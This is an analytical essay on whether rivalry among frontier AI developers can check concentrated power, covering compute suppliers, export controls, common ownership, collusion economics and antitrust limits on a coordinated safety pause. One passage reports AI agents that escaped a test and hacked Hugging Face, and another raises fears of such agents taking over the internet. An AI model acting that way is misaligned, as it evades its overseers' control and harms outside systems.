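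Outsiders can't easily see the whole network of suppliers. *Adding it Up* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) compared Anthropic's prospectus with its partners' own filings and found 18 relationships with suppliers, investors and hosts. Only four were named in both the prospectus and the partner's filings. Akamai, to which Anthropic has committed about $11.6 billion, doesn't appear in the prospectus. Anyone judging how independent two developers are would need better information than these filings provide.

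### What suppliers have done, and what they could do

A supplier can decide who gets scarce chips, raise prices, deliver late, end contracts or monitor how customers use its machines. Suppliers have done some of these things, mostly for ordinary business reasons.

Microsoft once had considerable control over OpenAI's access to computing power, because it was OpenAI's only cloud supplier for years and later had first claim on new work. According to Sacra's *OpenAI diversifies cloud compute partners*, an October 2025 agreement ended Microsoft's role as gatekeeper and let OpenAI divide its work among several clouds.

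Anthropic made an operating loss of $567 million in the third quarter of 2026, which it blamed mainly on short-term compute that "currently costs significantly more" than its long-term supply, according to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*. Sean reports that in October Microsoft told investors that some of the chips it rents from other companies would arrive later than planned. The high prices and the delays both look like results of a shortage, not attempts to weaken a rival. But a shortage also gives a hostile supplier an excuse, because customers would struggle to tell a deliberate delay from an unavoidable one.

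No cloud company is publicly known to have cut off a frontier developer, but cloud companies have cut off other customers. In January 2021, after the attack on the US Capitol, Amazon stopped hosting the social network Parler with about a day's notice because of violent posts. Parler was offline for about a month. A frontier developer would find it much harder to find a new host, because it needs hundreds of thousands of scarce chips.

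AI developers have also shown they will cut off a customer that gets too close to a competitor. In June 2025, when OpenAI was expected to buy the coding company Windsurf, Anthropic withdrew most of Windsurf's direct access to Claude models with less than a week's notice. Windsurf needed models rather than chips, but a cloud company that competes with an AI developer it serves could restrict access to its chips for the same reason.

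The other levers are only possibilities so far. Bologa reports that Gail Slater, former head of antitrust at the US Justice Department, worries that a dominant cloud company could give its own AI better access to compute. Anthropic similarly warns in its prospectus that suppliers may "prioritize their own compute needs". Some suppliers are also lenders. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*, describes up to $42 billion of credit from Broadcom for renting chips. The notes carry 9% interest if issued in normal conditions, or 13% if issued during what the contract calls a "Breach Period".

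Anthropic also warns that suppliers may "gain insight" into its business and its compute needs. Even if encryption hides a customer's data, the data center's operator can see how many chips the customer is using and how much power they draw. A competitor could use this to guess when a new model is coming. The same information could help expose a plot, since a cloud company might notice a huge training run that its customer had kept secret. But the cloud company would have to understand what it was seeing and be willing to report a very large customer.

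### How export controls turn suppliers into instruments of a state

A government can use a supplier's position without owning the supplier. Since October 2022 the United States has required a license to sell advanced AI chips to China. Nvidia has to obey because it is an American company. TSMC has to obey because the rules also cover certain products that foreign factories make with American tools or software, which every leading chip factory uses. The United States used a rule of this kind in 2020 to stop TSMC from making chips for Huawei. Under American pressure, the Dutch government has kept ASML from shipping EUV machines to China since 2019. A Chinese developer therefore can't avoid the controls just by ordering from another country.

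The US government can tighten or loosen these controls quickly. In April 2025 it began requiring a license to sell China the H20, a chip Nvidia had designed to satisfy earlier limits, and Nvidia took a $4.5 billion charge on inventory and purchase commitments it could no longer use. By August the government had agreed to allow sales in return for 15% of the revenue. In December President Trump said he would allow sales of the more powerful H200 in return for 25%. Nvidia wanted to sell to China throughout this period but needed the government's permission.

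Chip controls have not kept Chinese models far behind, though they limit how many copies Chinese developers can run. Those developers are among the few strong rivals that an American president can't command. Limiting their chips may be justified for military reasons, but it weakens one of the checks on anyone who might gain control of the American developers.

US controls on chip exports affect American developers' plans abroad, but they do not let the government stop chip deliveries to a developer inside the United States. OpenAI's data center project in Abu Dhabi, for example, needs American licenses for its Nvidia chips. The government can also apply export controls to models, as it did to Anthropic's in June 2026.

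### Why suppliers might not cut anyone off

Suppliers have strong reasons to keep several developers in business. If only one developer were left, it could bargain down the price of every chip and data center. Oracle already depends heavily on a single customer. AIStockWire counts roughly $300 billion for Oracle, all of it from OpenAI. Sean calculates that Anthropic's minimum payments to Amazon equal about 19% of the order backlog at Amazon's cloud business at the end of September. Neither supplier would drop such a customer lightly, and a supplier that broke its contract could face an enormous claim for damages.

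These incentives protect customers well over several years, but less well in a crisis that lasts a few months. A rich supplier can go that long without a customer's payments, while the customer can do very little without computers. A lawsuit would probably take longer than the crisis. Some suppliers also have a use for the capacity they take back. SpaceX would lose $3.1 billion a month by cancelling Anthropic's contracts, but it could give the chips to xAI. And profit offers no protection if a government orders the supplier to stop, as Nvidia's experience with the H20 shows.

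Developers protect themselves by dividing their orders among suppliers. Forlini reports that Anthropic spent years building software that distributes its work across clouds and four kinds of chip. Morningstar's *Anthropic’s IPO will be huge—and risky* quotes an analyst who thinks this gives Anthropic more room for error than a smaller developer has. He also distinguishes capacity under contract from capacity that has power and permits and is online. Only capacity that is already online would help in a crisis.

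Anthropic might be able to lose a lot of computing power and still serve its customers. In the first half of 2026 it spent $2.4 billion on running models for customers and $9.7 billion on computing and infrastructure for research, according to *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026). Zinner's figures imply a smaller total, but serving customers still accounts for only about a quarter of it. If Anthropic lost half its computing power, it could stop most of its research and keep its models running for the ministries and companies that rely on them. It would fall behind its rivals within months, so this would work better in a short crisis than in a long one.

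When every developer divides its orders among the same clouds, each company is safer, but a single cloud provider can weaken and observe all of them. Suppose three developers each rent 300,000 chips, and there are three clouds. If each developer uses a different cloud, losing one cloud disables one developer without affecting the other two. If they each rent 100,000 chips from every cloud, the same loss leaves all three running with 200,000 chips. A cloud provider that is also the developer trying to take control might prefer the second arrangement, because no rival would be left at full strength.

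Custom chips have made developers less dependent on Nvidia. Google can train its best models on chips of its own design, and Anthropic can use Google's or Amazon's. OpenAI has a deal with AMD for up to six gigawatts of capacity. Quartz's *Tracking OpenAI's flurry of deals with Nvidia, Walmart, AMD, and more* says the deal also gives OpenAI leverage in talks with Nvidia. These alternatives would help if Nvidia raised its prices or favored one developer for a few years, but they wouldn't help much within months unless a developer had already installed the other chips.

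Custom chips also bring new shared suppliers. Broadcom helps design chips for both Google and OpenAI, and Anthropic leases equipment from it. TSMC makes the chips for nearly all of these projects, so a company that replaces Nvidia's chips with its own usually still depends on the same factories. A stoppage in Taiwan would disrupt chip supplies for every American developer at about the same time. Their existing chips would keep working, but it would be harder for the others to catch up with whichever developer had the most chips.

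In a crisis lasting months, the safest developers would be those that own their chips and run their own data centers. Google and xAI come closest, and both rent computing capacity to Anthropic. Anthropic has begun to build up dedicated infrastructure under the name Anthropic Direct, with $125 billion in rent over five years, but outside partners will own the equipment and manage the data centers. Anthropic will depend less on its competitors but will still rely on these partners.

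## Do shared investors weaken the rivalry?

Amazon, Microsoft and Nvidia each own part of both Anthropic and OpenAI. Google owns part of Anthropic and part of SpaceX, the parent company of xAI. Economists call it common ownership when one investor holds stakes in competing firms, and some think it makes those firms compete less.

Suppose developer A cuts its prices and takes customers from developer B. A's profit rises by $60 million and B's falls by $100 million, because the customers keep some of the money. An investor who owns 10% of A and none of B gains $6 million. An investor who owns 10% of both gains $6 million on A, loses $10 million on B, and ends up $4 million worse off. If A's managers want to please the second investor, they will leave prices alone, and they can do so without making a deal with B or even talking to it.

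### Adding ownership to the concentration index

The modified HHI (MHHI) starts from the ordinary HHI and adds something for each pair of firms with owners in common:

MHHI = HHI + Σ sⱼ × sₖ × wⱼₖ (over every pair of different firms, counted in both directions)

wⱼₖ = Σ(γᵢⱼ × βᵢₖ) ÷ Σ(γᵢⱼ × βᵢⱼ) (over all investors)

Here sⱼ is firm j's percentage market share, βᵢₖ is the fraction of firm k that investor i owns, and γᵢⱼ is investor i's fraction of control over firm j, which researchers usually infer from votes. The weight wⱼₖ is how much firm j's managers care about firm k's profit. If wⱼₖ is 0.3, they value a dollar of firm k's profit as much as 30 cents of their own firm's profit.

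Suppose firms A and B each have half the market, so the HHI is 5,000. A different founder owns 60% of each firm, one fund owns the other 40% of both, and votes follow shares. The founder of A owns none of B, so only the fund contributes to the numerator, which is 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16. The denominator is 0.6² + 0.4² = 0.52. The weight is therefore about 0.31, and the index rises by 2 × 50 × 50 × 0.31, or roughly 1,540 points. An MHHI of 6,540 corresponds to about 1.5 equal-sized firms instead of two.

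If the fund's shares carry no votes, the founders have all the control. The weight drops to zero and the MHHI returns to 5,000, even though the fund owns as much as before. Most of the Anthropic shares that its rivals and suppliers hold are non-voting.

### What happened to air fares

*Anticompetitive Effects of Common Ownership* (Azar, Schmalz and Tecu, 2014 working paper, final version 2018) provides the best-known evidence. A few big investors owned shares in several American airlines at once. Because different airlines fly different routes, common ownership varied from route to route, and it also changed over time. The economists calculated the MHHI for each route from 2001 to 2014 and found that fares rose more on the routes where common ownership rose more. Their estimates implied that fares on the average route were 3% to 7% higher than they would have been with separate owners. Common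 ownership added ten times as much to concentration as the increase regulators then presumed harmful in a merger.

This correlation could have other causes, so Azar and colleagues also studied BlackRock's 2009 purchase of Barclays Global Investors, another large asset manager. The purchase had little to do with airlines, but it put two sets of airline shares under one manager. Fares rose more on the routes where the purchase should have increased common ownership most.

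Critics object that the MHHI depends on market shares as well as ownership. If an airline expands on a route, the index can change even if nobody trades any stock, and whatever made the airline expand may also have changed the fares. Dennis, Gerardi and Schenone ran "placebo" tests, which check whether a result persists when the supposed cause is removed. They concluded that the correlation came entirely from the link between market shares and fares. Azar, Schmalz and Tecu replied that the tests did not show this. The objection applies less to the BlackRock comparison, which relies on a change in who owned the stock.

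It is also unclear how a fund with 5% of an airline would get it to raise the fare from Denver to Dallas. Schmalz and other co-authors later suggested that the fund doesn't have to intervene in pricing, because shareholders who hold shares across the industry may approve pay packages that reward executives less for beating their rivals.

*Revisiting the Anticompetitive Effects of Common Ownership*, a later paper by Azar and Xavier Vives, complicates the original finding. Fares were higher where investors owned several airlines, but lower where they also owned companies in other industries. An investor who owns hotels and consulting firms as well as airlines can gain from cheap flights. Common ownership by BlackRock, Vanguard and State Street, whose index funds hold shares across nearly the whole stock market, was associated with lower fares, while common ownership by other shareholders was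 associated with higher ones.

The airline evidence therefore makes a price effect plausible but doesn't establish one. If the later result carries over to AI, index funds are less worrying owners than Amazon and Google, because index funds also own the companies that buy AI. Amazon and Google buy a lot of AI too, but they have much larger stakes in a few rivals.

### Who owns the developers

Anthropic sold shares to the public in November 2026. *Amazon and Google will own nearly 30% of Anthropic after today's IPO* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports stakes of 14.6% for Amazon and 13.4% for Google, based on the final prospectus. Amazon also holds notes that would raise its stake to 23.6% if it could convert them all into shares, but its contract limits how many it can convert. AMD, Broadcom, Google, Micron, Microsoft, Nvidia and TSMC's investment arm bought another $26 billion of stock in a private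 sale at the same time (Anthropic, 2026).

Amazon, Google and the other buyers in the private sale hold Class N shares, which generally have no votes. The shares usually become voting shares if the owner sells them to an unrelated buyer, according to Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). An unrelated buyer of Amazon's shares could therefore vote against Anthropic's founders, though Amazon itself generally can't.

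Even those buyers could not outvote the founders, who hold 50.1% of the general vote through a single Class F share with no claim on profits. Zinner (2026) explains in *Anthropic After the IPO* that this vote elects three of the seven directors. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust elects the other four, and the existing trustees choose new trustees. Mowshowitz points out that the founders and employees can overrule the trust if they act together.

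OpenAI's ownership is harder to establish because the company filed its listing documents confidentially in June (Wheatley 2026, *OpenAI confidentially files its IPO paperwork*). Microsoft received a stake of about 27% in the October 2025 restructuring (Fortune 2025), and the nonprofit OpenAI Foundation kept control. In February 2026, OpenAI announced investments of $50 billion from Amazon, $30 billion from Nvidia and $30 billion from the Japanese investor SoftBank (OpenAI 2026, *Scaling AI for everyone*).

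Longport's *Leaked OpenAI Equity Structure* describes a supposedly leaked table from April that gives Microsoft 26.8% of OpenAI, the foundation 25.8%, SoftBank 11.7%, Amazon 4.7% and Nvidia 3.5%. The VC Corner says the document is labeled as estimated and reconstructed. Another reason to doubt the table is that new investors had just agreed to put in $122 billion at a valuation of $852 billion, which would give them about 14% of the company. Unless Microsoft bought more shares, its 27% stake should have shrunk to about 23% once all that money arrived.

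Elon Musk held 85.1% of the votes at SpaceX, which owns xAI, before SpaceX's shares went on sale in June, according to Axios' *Elon Musk's SpaceX IPO filing is out* (2026). Dina (2026) reported in *Google reveals it holds $94.1bn in SpaceX shares* that Google's stake in SpaceX was worth $94.1 billion in July.

| Developer | Competitors and suppliers that own part of it | Who controls the votes |
|---|---|---|
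| Anthropic | Amazon, Google, Microsoft, Nvidia, AMD, Broadcom, Micron, TSMC | Founders (three directors) and the trust (four) |
| OpenAI | Microsoft, Amazon, Nvidia | OpenAI Foundation |
| xAI | Google, through SpaceX | Elon Musk |
| Google | None with a large stake | Larry Page and Sergey Brin |
| Meta | None with a large stake | Mark Zuckerberg |

BlackRock, Vanguard and State Street together typically own roughly a fifth of large American companies, including Google, Meta, Amazon, Microsoft and Nvidia. They will also acquire shares in SpaceX and Anthropic as those companies join the indexes their funds track. But Page and Brin have a narrow majority of the votes at Google, and Zuckerberg has about 61% at Meta. The index funds' votes count for more at Amazon, Microsoft and Nvidia, which have no controlling founder.

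### Votes

If investors can influence a developer only by voting, common ownership should hardly affect how Anthropic, OpenAI or xAI behaves. It might affect the investors themselves more. When Anthropic loses a dollar of profit, Google loses 13.4 cents through its shares, so taking that dollar from Anthropic leaves Google only 86.6 cents better off, which is still a good reason to compete. With Menlo Ventures' figures for API spending, the effect adds about 66 points (55 × 9 × 0.134) to the HHI, less than the 100-point increase at which US regulators would presume a merger harmful.

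All of this is about prices, but an investor would think differently about a coup. Suppose a company has a $3 trillion business and a $150 billion stake in the developer trying to take control. If the takeover tripled the value of the stake, the company would gain $300 billion. It would lose the same amount if the new ruler took a tenth of the company's business. A ruler whom nobody could resist could also cancel the shares. An index fund that owns the whole economy has even more to lose. Most shareholders who understood what was happening would therefore want the other developers to resist.

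The founders' control protects their companies from an investor who wants them to give in, but it also leaves the decision to very few people. If Musk decided that xAI should stay out of a fight, nobody else at SpaceX could outvote him. If a founder seeks power himself, his shareholders can't remove him. Anthropic is somewhat safer in this respect because the trust can replace the majority of its board.

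### Information

A competitor that invests in a company often learns things about it that other competitors don't know. In May 2026 SpaceX's board included Donald Harrison, a Google executive, according to IBTimes UK's *Musk to Seize Total Control of SpaceX IPO*. Directors have a duty to keep a company's secrets, but if someone were trying to take control through Google, xAI would have good reason not to discuss in front of him how it planned to resist. The cloud companies that sell Claude to their customers also learn about Anthropic's pricing. About 44% of Anthropic's revenue in the first nine months of 2026 came through their marketplaces, up from 11% in 2023.

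An investor's access to information can also strengthen the check. The 2025 agreement gives Microsoft access to OpenAI's technology, including any AGI, through 2032. If the agreement works as intended, an OpenAI executive could not easily keep the best model from everyone outside the company. But Microsoft would have to know that the model existed, and someone hiding it would be unlikely to tell a shareholder.

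### Financial dependence

Withholding funding is the most likely way for an investor to stop a developer from resisting, because it doesn't require voting rights. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Valued at $852 Billion After Mega $122 Billion Round* (2026) reports that $35 billion of Amazon's $50 billion depends on OpenAI going public or reaching a technological milestone. Rijo found that Google could tie $30 billion of its funding for Anthropic to revenue targets. Such conditions are ordinary in large investments, and Zinner notes that the existence of these rights doesn't show that a supplier has used them to pressure Anthropic.

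Anthropic is much less exposed than it was. It expected to keep about $117 billion from the November share sales, while $70.7 billion of its contractual commitments fall due in the year after September 30. It could probably manage without the $10 billion that Google may still have to provide. OpenAI still makes heavy losses and regularly needs new money, so it might quickly run short of cash if it opposed a bid for control by one of its main backers.

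### Suppliers that pay their own customers

Some of the money that suppliers invest in AI developers comes back to them as sales. AMD agreed to buy up to $5 billion of Anthropic's stock as Anthropic received and installed AMD's chips. Broadcom has given Anthropic $42 billion of credit for chip rent. When Anthropic uses the credit, Broadcom accepts a promise to pay later instead of cash and adds the interest to the debt. At 9% a year, $1 billion of unpaid rent would grow to about $1.56 billion after five years. Broadcom also bought about $1 billion of Anthropic's stock in November.

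This is called circular financing. It can be sensible, since a chip maker that believes in a customer may be willing to wait for payment. It also keeps more developers in business than customers' payments alone would support, which strengthens competition as a check on any single controller. But it makes demand look stronger than it is, and it concentrates losses. If Anthropic's customers stopped paying, Broadcom could lose its rent, its loans and the value of its shares at the same time.

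The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026), published in November, calls the financing of AI "increasingly complex, circular and opaque" and warns that trouble in one place is increasingly likely to spread to others. Circular deals tie companies' finances together, and if one company fails, lenders who can't tell which others will suffer may stop lending to all of them. Morningstar's *BOE Warns Scale and Breadth Of AI Financing Poses Threat* (2026) reports the Bank's estimate that the biggest cloud companies will issue more than $305 billion of AI-related bonds this year. *Bank of England Warns AI's $4 Trillion Financing Web Could Spread Stress* (Faisal, 2026) puts their total exposure at just over $4 trillion. That figure combines existing debt with leases, guarantees and promises to buy, and it is not a forecast of losses.

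The links that worry the Bank as a risk to the financial system also matter for rivalry between developers. Nvidia, Amazon and Microsoft have money in both Anthropic and OpenAI. A crash that forced them to stop investing could weaken both developers in the same month, so it is a possible common-cause failure. Google would suffer less, even if it had to write down its shares in Anthropic and SpaceX, because it doesn't rely on investors to pay for its AI.

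### What competition authorities found

In January 2024, the US Federal Trade Commission ordered Microsoft, Amazon, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic to hand over details of their partnerships. Its staff reported a year later that the cloud companies had received rights to a share of revenue and, in some cases, to be consulted or to have a degree of exclusivity. The developers had to spend much of the investment on their investors' cloud services. The staff warned that the deals could limit other companies' access to computing power and talent, give the investors sensitive information, and make it harder for developers to switch clouds. They did not conclude that anyone had broken the law.

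European authorities mostly asked whether an investment amounted to a merger. The European Commission decided in 2024 that Microsoft had not acquired lasting control of OpenAI. Britain's Competition and Markets Authority concluded in March 2025 that Microsoft had material influence over OpenAI but not control of its policy, so it did not open a full merger investigation. It had already found that Google's partnership with Anthropic didn't give Google material influence. It dropped its review of Amazon's partnership with Anthropic because Anthropic's British sales and the companies' combined market share were too small to qualify for merger review.

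Those decisions came before the investments of 2026, and Anthropic's British sales are probably no longer too small. Lina Khan, who opened the American inquiry when she led the FTC, said in November that the stakes create "the deep kind of conflicts" that had worried regulators. But regulators might well reach the same answer in a new merger review, since Amazon and Google still have no votes at Anthropic. Tests of control are a poor way to detect financial dependence, which can be severe even when the investor has no say in how the company is run.

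## Can the rivals agree to stop competing?

On September 12, 2026, the leaders of Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind all said publicly that AI development should slow down for safety reasons. But companies that can slow down together might coordinate on other things, and a developer that has an understanding with its rivals may be less willing to expose or resist them. Companies can even hold back from competing without an agreement.

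### Holding back without a word

Suppose four developers sell equally good models and publish their prices. While they all charge a high price, they share a profit of $400 million a quarter, or $100 million each. A developer that charges slightly less takes every customer and earns almost the whole $400 million. But the others cut their prices the next quarter, and nobody makes a profit in the price war that follows. If every developer expects this, they may all keep their prices high without discussing it, which economists call tacit coordination.

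Whether it lasts depends on how much the developers value future profit. If a dollar next quarter is worth w dollars to a developer today, keeping the high price is worth $100 million × (1 + w + w² + …), which equals $100 million ÷ (1 − w). Cheating is worth $400 million, once. Keeping the price is therefore at least as good as cheating if w is 0.75 or more. For n equal firms that share a total profit P, the condition is:

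(P ÷ n) ÷ (1 − w) ≥ P, which gives w ≥ 1 − 1/n

With two firms, an agreement not to compete holds only if each firm values a dollar earned next quarter at 50 cents or more today. The threshold is 75 cents with four firms and about 83 cents with six. Coordination gets harder as the number of firms rises because each has a smaller share to protect and more to gain by cheating.

A firm that discounts the future by 10% a year values next quarter's dollar at about 98 cents, so even six firms would easily meet the condition. Meeting it means that coordination could last, but the firms would still have to start coordinating, and in laboratory experiments larger groups usually fail to.

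In *Two Are Few and Four Are Many*, Huck, Normann and Oechssler (2004) had people play managers of competing firms who chose how much to produce, round after round, against the same rivals. Pairs sometimes held back production to keep the price up. Groups of three produced about as much as theory predicts for firms that don't cooperate, and groups of four or five never colluded.

Rivals can collude more easily when they can talk to each other. In *Explicit vs. Tacit Collusion*, Fonseca and Normann (2012) ran experimental markets of two, four, six and eight price-setting firms and let some of the groups exchange messages. The groups that exchanged messages made higher profits at every size, with medium-sized groups gaining the most, and groups kept colluding after the experimenters stopped the messages. Four AI developers would probably struggle to coordinate without communicating, but regular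 meetings could make it much easier.

AI developers differ from the firms in the model in several ways, including having unequal market shares. If coordination preserved today's shares of business spending on model APIs, a firm with share s would cooperate only if w were at least 1 − s. That minimum is 0.45 for Anthropic, 0.69 for OpenAI and 0.91 for Google, so Google, with the smallest share of the three, would be the most tempted to cheat.

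Developers can also hide a training run much more easily than a price cut. If the others need k months to notice, the cheater keeps the whole profit for k months, and the condition becomes wᵏ ≥ 1 − 1/n. Suppose a developer values next month's dollar at 95 cents (w = 0.95) because the market changes so fast. Two firms could then sustain coordination if cheating took up to 13 months to detect, but four firms could do so only if it took at most five months, and six firms only if it took at most three.

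The model also assumes that the others can punish a cheater. A developer that secretly automated its research might get so far ahead that they couldn't, and then no value of w would be high enough to deter cheating. Rapid growth, by contrast, makes cheating less attractive, because a firm has more reason to protect its share of a market that will be much bigger next year.

### From a petition to a lawsuit

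In June 2026, Anthropic called for the option of a coordinated pause. On July 28, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". The signers included Dario Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). They asked the US government to support an international effort to build the technical and governance tools for slowing AI development, but did not ask any company to slow down yet. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of them, said they wanted the option of a pause rather than a pause itself.

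The statement's signers worried that a company that slowed down alone would fall behind. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* compares this to the prisoner's dilemma, in which two players would both do better by cooperating, but each has a reason to betray the other. Individual employees signed the statement, but the article reports that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said his company had helped shape its wording.

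Amodei went further on September 12 in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). He wrote that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since roughly the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors. He was also alarmed by the OpenAI agents that had escaped from a test in July and hacked Hugging Face. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar but more capable group could take over the whole internet.

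Amodei proposed three steps. First, every frontier developer would give outside evaluators the same kind of access that employees have. Anthropic promised to do this regardless of what its rivals did. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits to the speed of "unchecked AI progress". Third, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. He did not want to halt training, and he acknowledged that some forms of the second step were legally difficult and would need government support.

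*AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the four biggest laboratories endorsed a slower pace within nine hours. Elon Musk posted "Dario is right", and Altman told OpenAI's staff that the company was considering slowing down, according to *AI leaders join call for a slowdown in new developments* (Gibson, 2026). Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind also agreed publicly. Altman welcomed the idea of federal safety rules but wrote that OpenAI did not need to wait for an antitrust exemption to begin.

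Six days later, four subscribers to ChatGPT, Claude, Grok and Gemini sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI in a federal court in California. They want to represent paying subscribers across the country. Associated Press' *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026) reports their claim that the four companies, the chief rivals in AI, agreed that progress "should be slower than competition would otherwise produce". They argue that subscribers will get less for their money as a result. The plaintiffs object to a private agreement, not to the companies asking Congress for regulation or an antitrust exemption.

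News outlets do not appear to have reported any ruling in the case by early December 2026. Antitrust class actions often take years, so the law may stay unclear for much of the time the developers want to coordinate.

### Why a pause can look like a cartel

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust law, bans agreements that restrain trade. Courts judge most agreements between competitors by the "rule of reason", weighing the harm to competition against the benefits. They treat a few kinds, including agreements to limit output, as illegal per se, meaning that they won't consider any justification.

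In *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, Felstead (2026) explains that a coordinated pause could be treated as automatically illegal, because competitors would be agreeing to stop developing and releasing products. If a court instead weighed the pause's benefits and harms under the rule of reason, it still might not accept safety as a benefit. In 1978 an association of engineers told the Supreme Court that its ban on competitive bidding protected the public from dangerous work. The Court rejected this argument as an attack on the basic policy of the Sherman Act, which assumes that competition produces better results. Felstead thinks a court might be more lenient about AI, since most of the people at risk are not party to any sale. But a company's lawyers would still have to consider the risk of years of litigation and damages of three times the plaintiffs' losses.

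The legal risk depends on how the developers arrange the pause. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025) assesses four designs by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett. In each, a developer whose model fails a test for dangerous capabilities stops work on it, and other developers stop work on similar models until they have dealt with the danger.

| Design | Why the other developers pause | Antitrust risk |
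|---|---|---|
| Voluntary pausing | Each decides for itself, under public pressure | Low |
| Pausing agreement | They have signed a contract with one another | High, possibly illegal per se |
| Mutual auditor | Each has a separate contract with the same auditor, who tells it to pause | In between |
| Pausing requirement | A law or regulation orders them to | None |

A pause is more likely to hold if the developers commit themselves in advance, tell one another about failed tests, let someone verify that they have stopped, and penalize anyone who cheats. In the example with four firms, coordination fails if cheating can stay hidden for six months but survives if inspectors find it within one month. Felstead points out that the measures that help a pause hold would also help prove in court that an agreement existed and what its terms were. The inspectors, for example, would be good witnesses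 for a plaintiff.

A slowdown without an agreement is legally much safer. In *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007), consumers accused regional telephone companies of conspiring to stay out of one another's territories. The Supreme Court held that parallel behavior was not enough to support the claim, because each company could have had its own reasons.

The September lawsuit depends on whether the four leaders agreed to something or just held the same opinion. Courts can infer an agreement without a signed contract, and a public proposal followed by three acceptances on the same day looks a little like an agreement. But the reported replies contain no speed limit, starting date or penalty. Amodei had also written that industry-wide limits still required coordination, which suggests that nobody had settled them.

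The companies also don't appear to have slowed down afterward. Google released all four of its Gemini 4 models in October and November, and Anthropic had released Claude Fable 5.2 by early December. They might have moved even faster without the September statements, but this doesn't look like a working cartel. OpenAI did delay its Astra model to strengthen safeguards, but that was before Amodei published his essay.

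### Waivers and exemptions

Amodei asked the government for a "narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". Such a waiver might protect a meeting about test results but not an agreement to stop training. Developers would need broader protection for the second step of his plan.

Congress could amend a 1993 law that protects joint research. Under that law, courts must judge companies' conduct in carrying out a joint research contract by the rule of reason, and damages can be limited to the plaintiffs' actual losses. But the law excludes agreements that restrict the sale of products, so Felstead suggests an exception for safety pauses that are reviewable, temporary and tied to specific dangers. The Law Reform Institute has drafted a different bill, modeled on an exemption for sharing information about cyberattacks. It would let developers exchange information and assistance to reduce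 the risks of frontier models, which would help them warn one another, but its wording does not clearly cover a promise to stop work.

The Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission could act without Congress by issuing new guidelines on cooperation between competitors to replace those they withdrew in December 2024. The old guidelines usually treated a collaboration as safe if the companies' combined market share was 20% or less, which wouldn't help three developers with about 95% of API spending. The agencies could write a special rule for AI safety, but guidelines only describe how the agencies will enforce the law, so private plaintiffs, such as the four subscribers, could still sue.

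A law that required developers to pause when their models reached specified levels of danger would avoid the problem, because developers who obey a law are not conspiring. Amodei moved in this direction in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), which proposes legislation that would include speed limits and embedded evaluators. A White House accord had already advocated a step similar to embedded evaluators. President Trump had rejected the September calls for regulation.

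The objections to an exemption are mostly about trust. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the industry's request for one a ruse. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, asks whether the AI industry should police itself and notes that Amodei is proposing a slowdown while his company is winning the race. Felstead wants clearer protection for safety work but opposes a general exemption, and warns that companies could use a badly designed one as cover for ordinary collusion.

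These objections apply most strongly to an exemption that lets the companies choose the speed limit themselves, and less to a law that sets the limit in public, though the companies would certainly try to influence that law.

### Who would gain from going slower?

*How an 'AI freeze' could make big AI companies bigger* (Allyn, 2026) reports that critics fear a slowdown would protect the leading companies just as others are trying to catch up. But in an August post on X, Amodei wrote that Anthropic's preferred version would slow the very best models "while not constraining those who are catching up". He added that this would hurt the frontier companies' business and help their challengers.

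A limit on the pace of AI progress can lengthen the leader's lead or erase it, depending on whom the limit covers. Suppose a leader is 30 points ahead of a follower on some index of ability, and both improve by ten points a month, so the follower is three months behind. If a new rule limits everyone to four points a month, the follower stays 30 points behind and now needs seven and a half months to reach the leader's current level. If the rule limits only the best models, the follower gains six points a month on the leader and catches up in five months, after which the limit applies to both.

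Amodei's version would therefore tend to bring several developers to about the same level, which is the first condition for competition to check power. It would also make it harder for one developer to gain a lead that the others can't close by automating its research. Musk had a commercial reason to agree with it, because xAI would gain if Anthropic and OpenAI slowed down.

In practice the followers might catch up more slowly than in the example, because they learn partly from the leader's models and a slower leader gives them less to copy. Amodei also doesn't want every follower to catch up. He supports limits on chip exports to China, and he wrote in his September essay that coordinated pacing would preserve the American lead. He also wrote there that frontier developers could do their safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage", which is hard to reconcile with his August claim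 that pacing would hurt their business. He may have meant their advantage over one another, but a challenger would be right to ask for the exact rule.

The rule would also have to cover a developer's private models, since a leader can pull ahead without releasing anything. The embedded evaluators may therefore be the most valuable part of the plan. They could find a secret training run, and perhaps a chief executive's unmonitored use of a model, even if nobody agreed to slow down. Anthropic has begun working with such evaluators.

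A small group could abuse a slowdown more easily if it also controlled the exceptions. Suppose the four companies agreed to pause but allowed one of them to continue a project for the military. That company's lead would grow while the others paused, and they would have promised not to respond.

### From pace to access and politics

To coordinate on pace, developers would need to know something about one another's unreleased models and training plans. Felstead warns that sharing release dates or pricing plans can make tacit coordination easier, even if the companies meet to discuss safety. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI can already talk through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group to which they all belong. Few details of its information-sharing arrangement are public. In 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic also tested each other's public models. Such testing is useful for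 safety, and most of it is probably legal.

Developers could do more damage by coordinating on access than by coordinating on price. Anthropic and OpenAI already vet customers for some of their most capable models, but each makes its own decisions. If they used a common list, an opposition party or a newspaper that one company refused could not turn to another, even though the number of developers hadn't changed.

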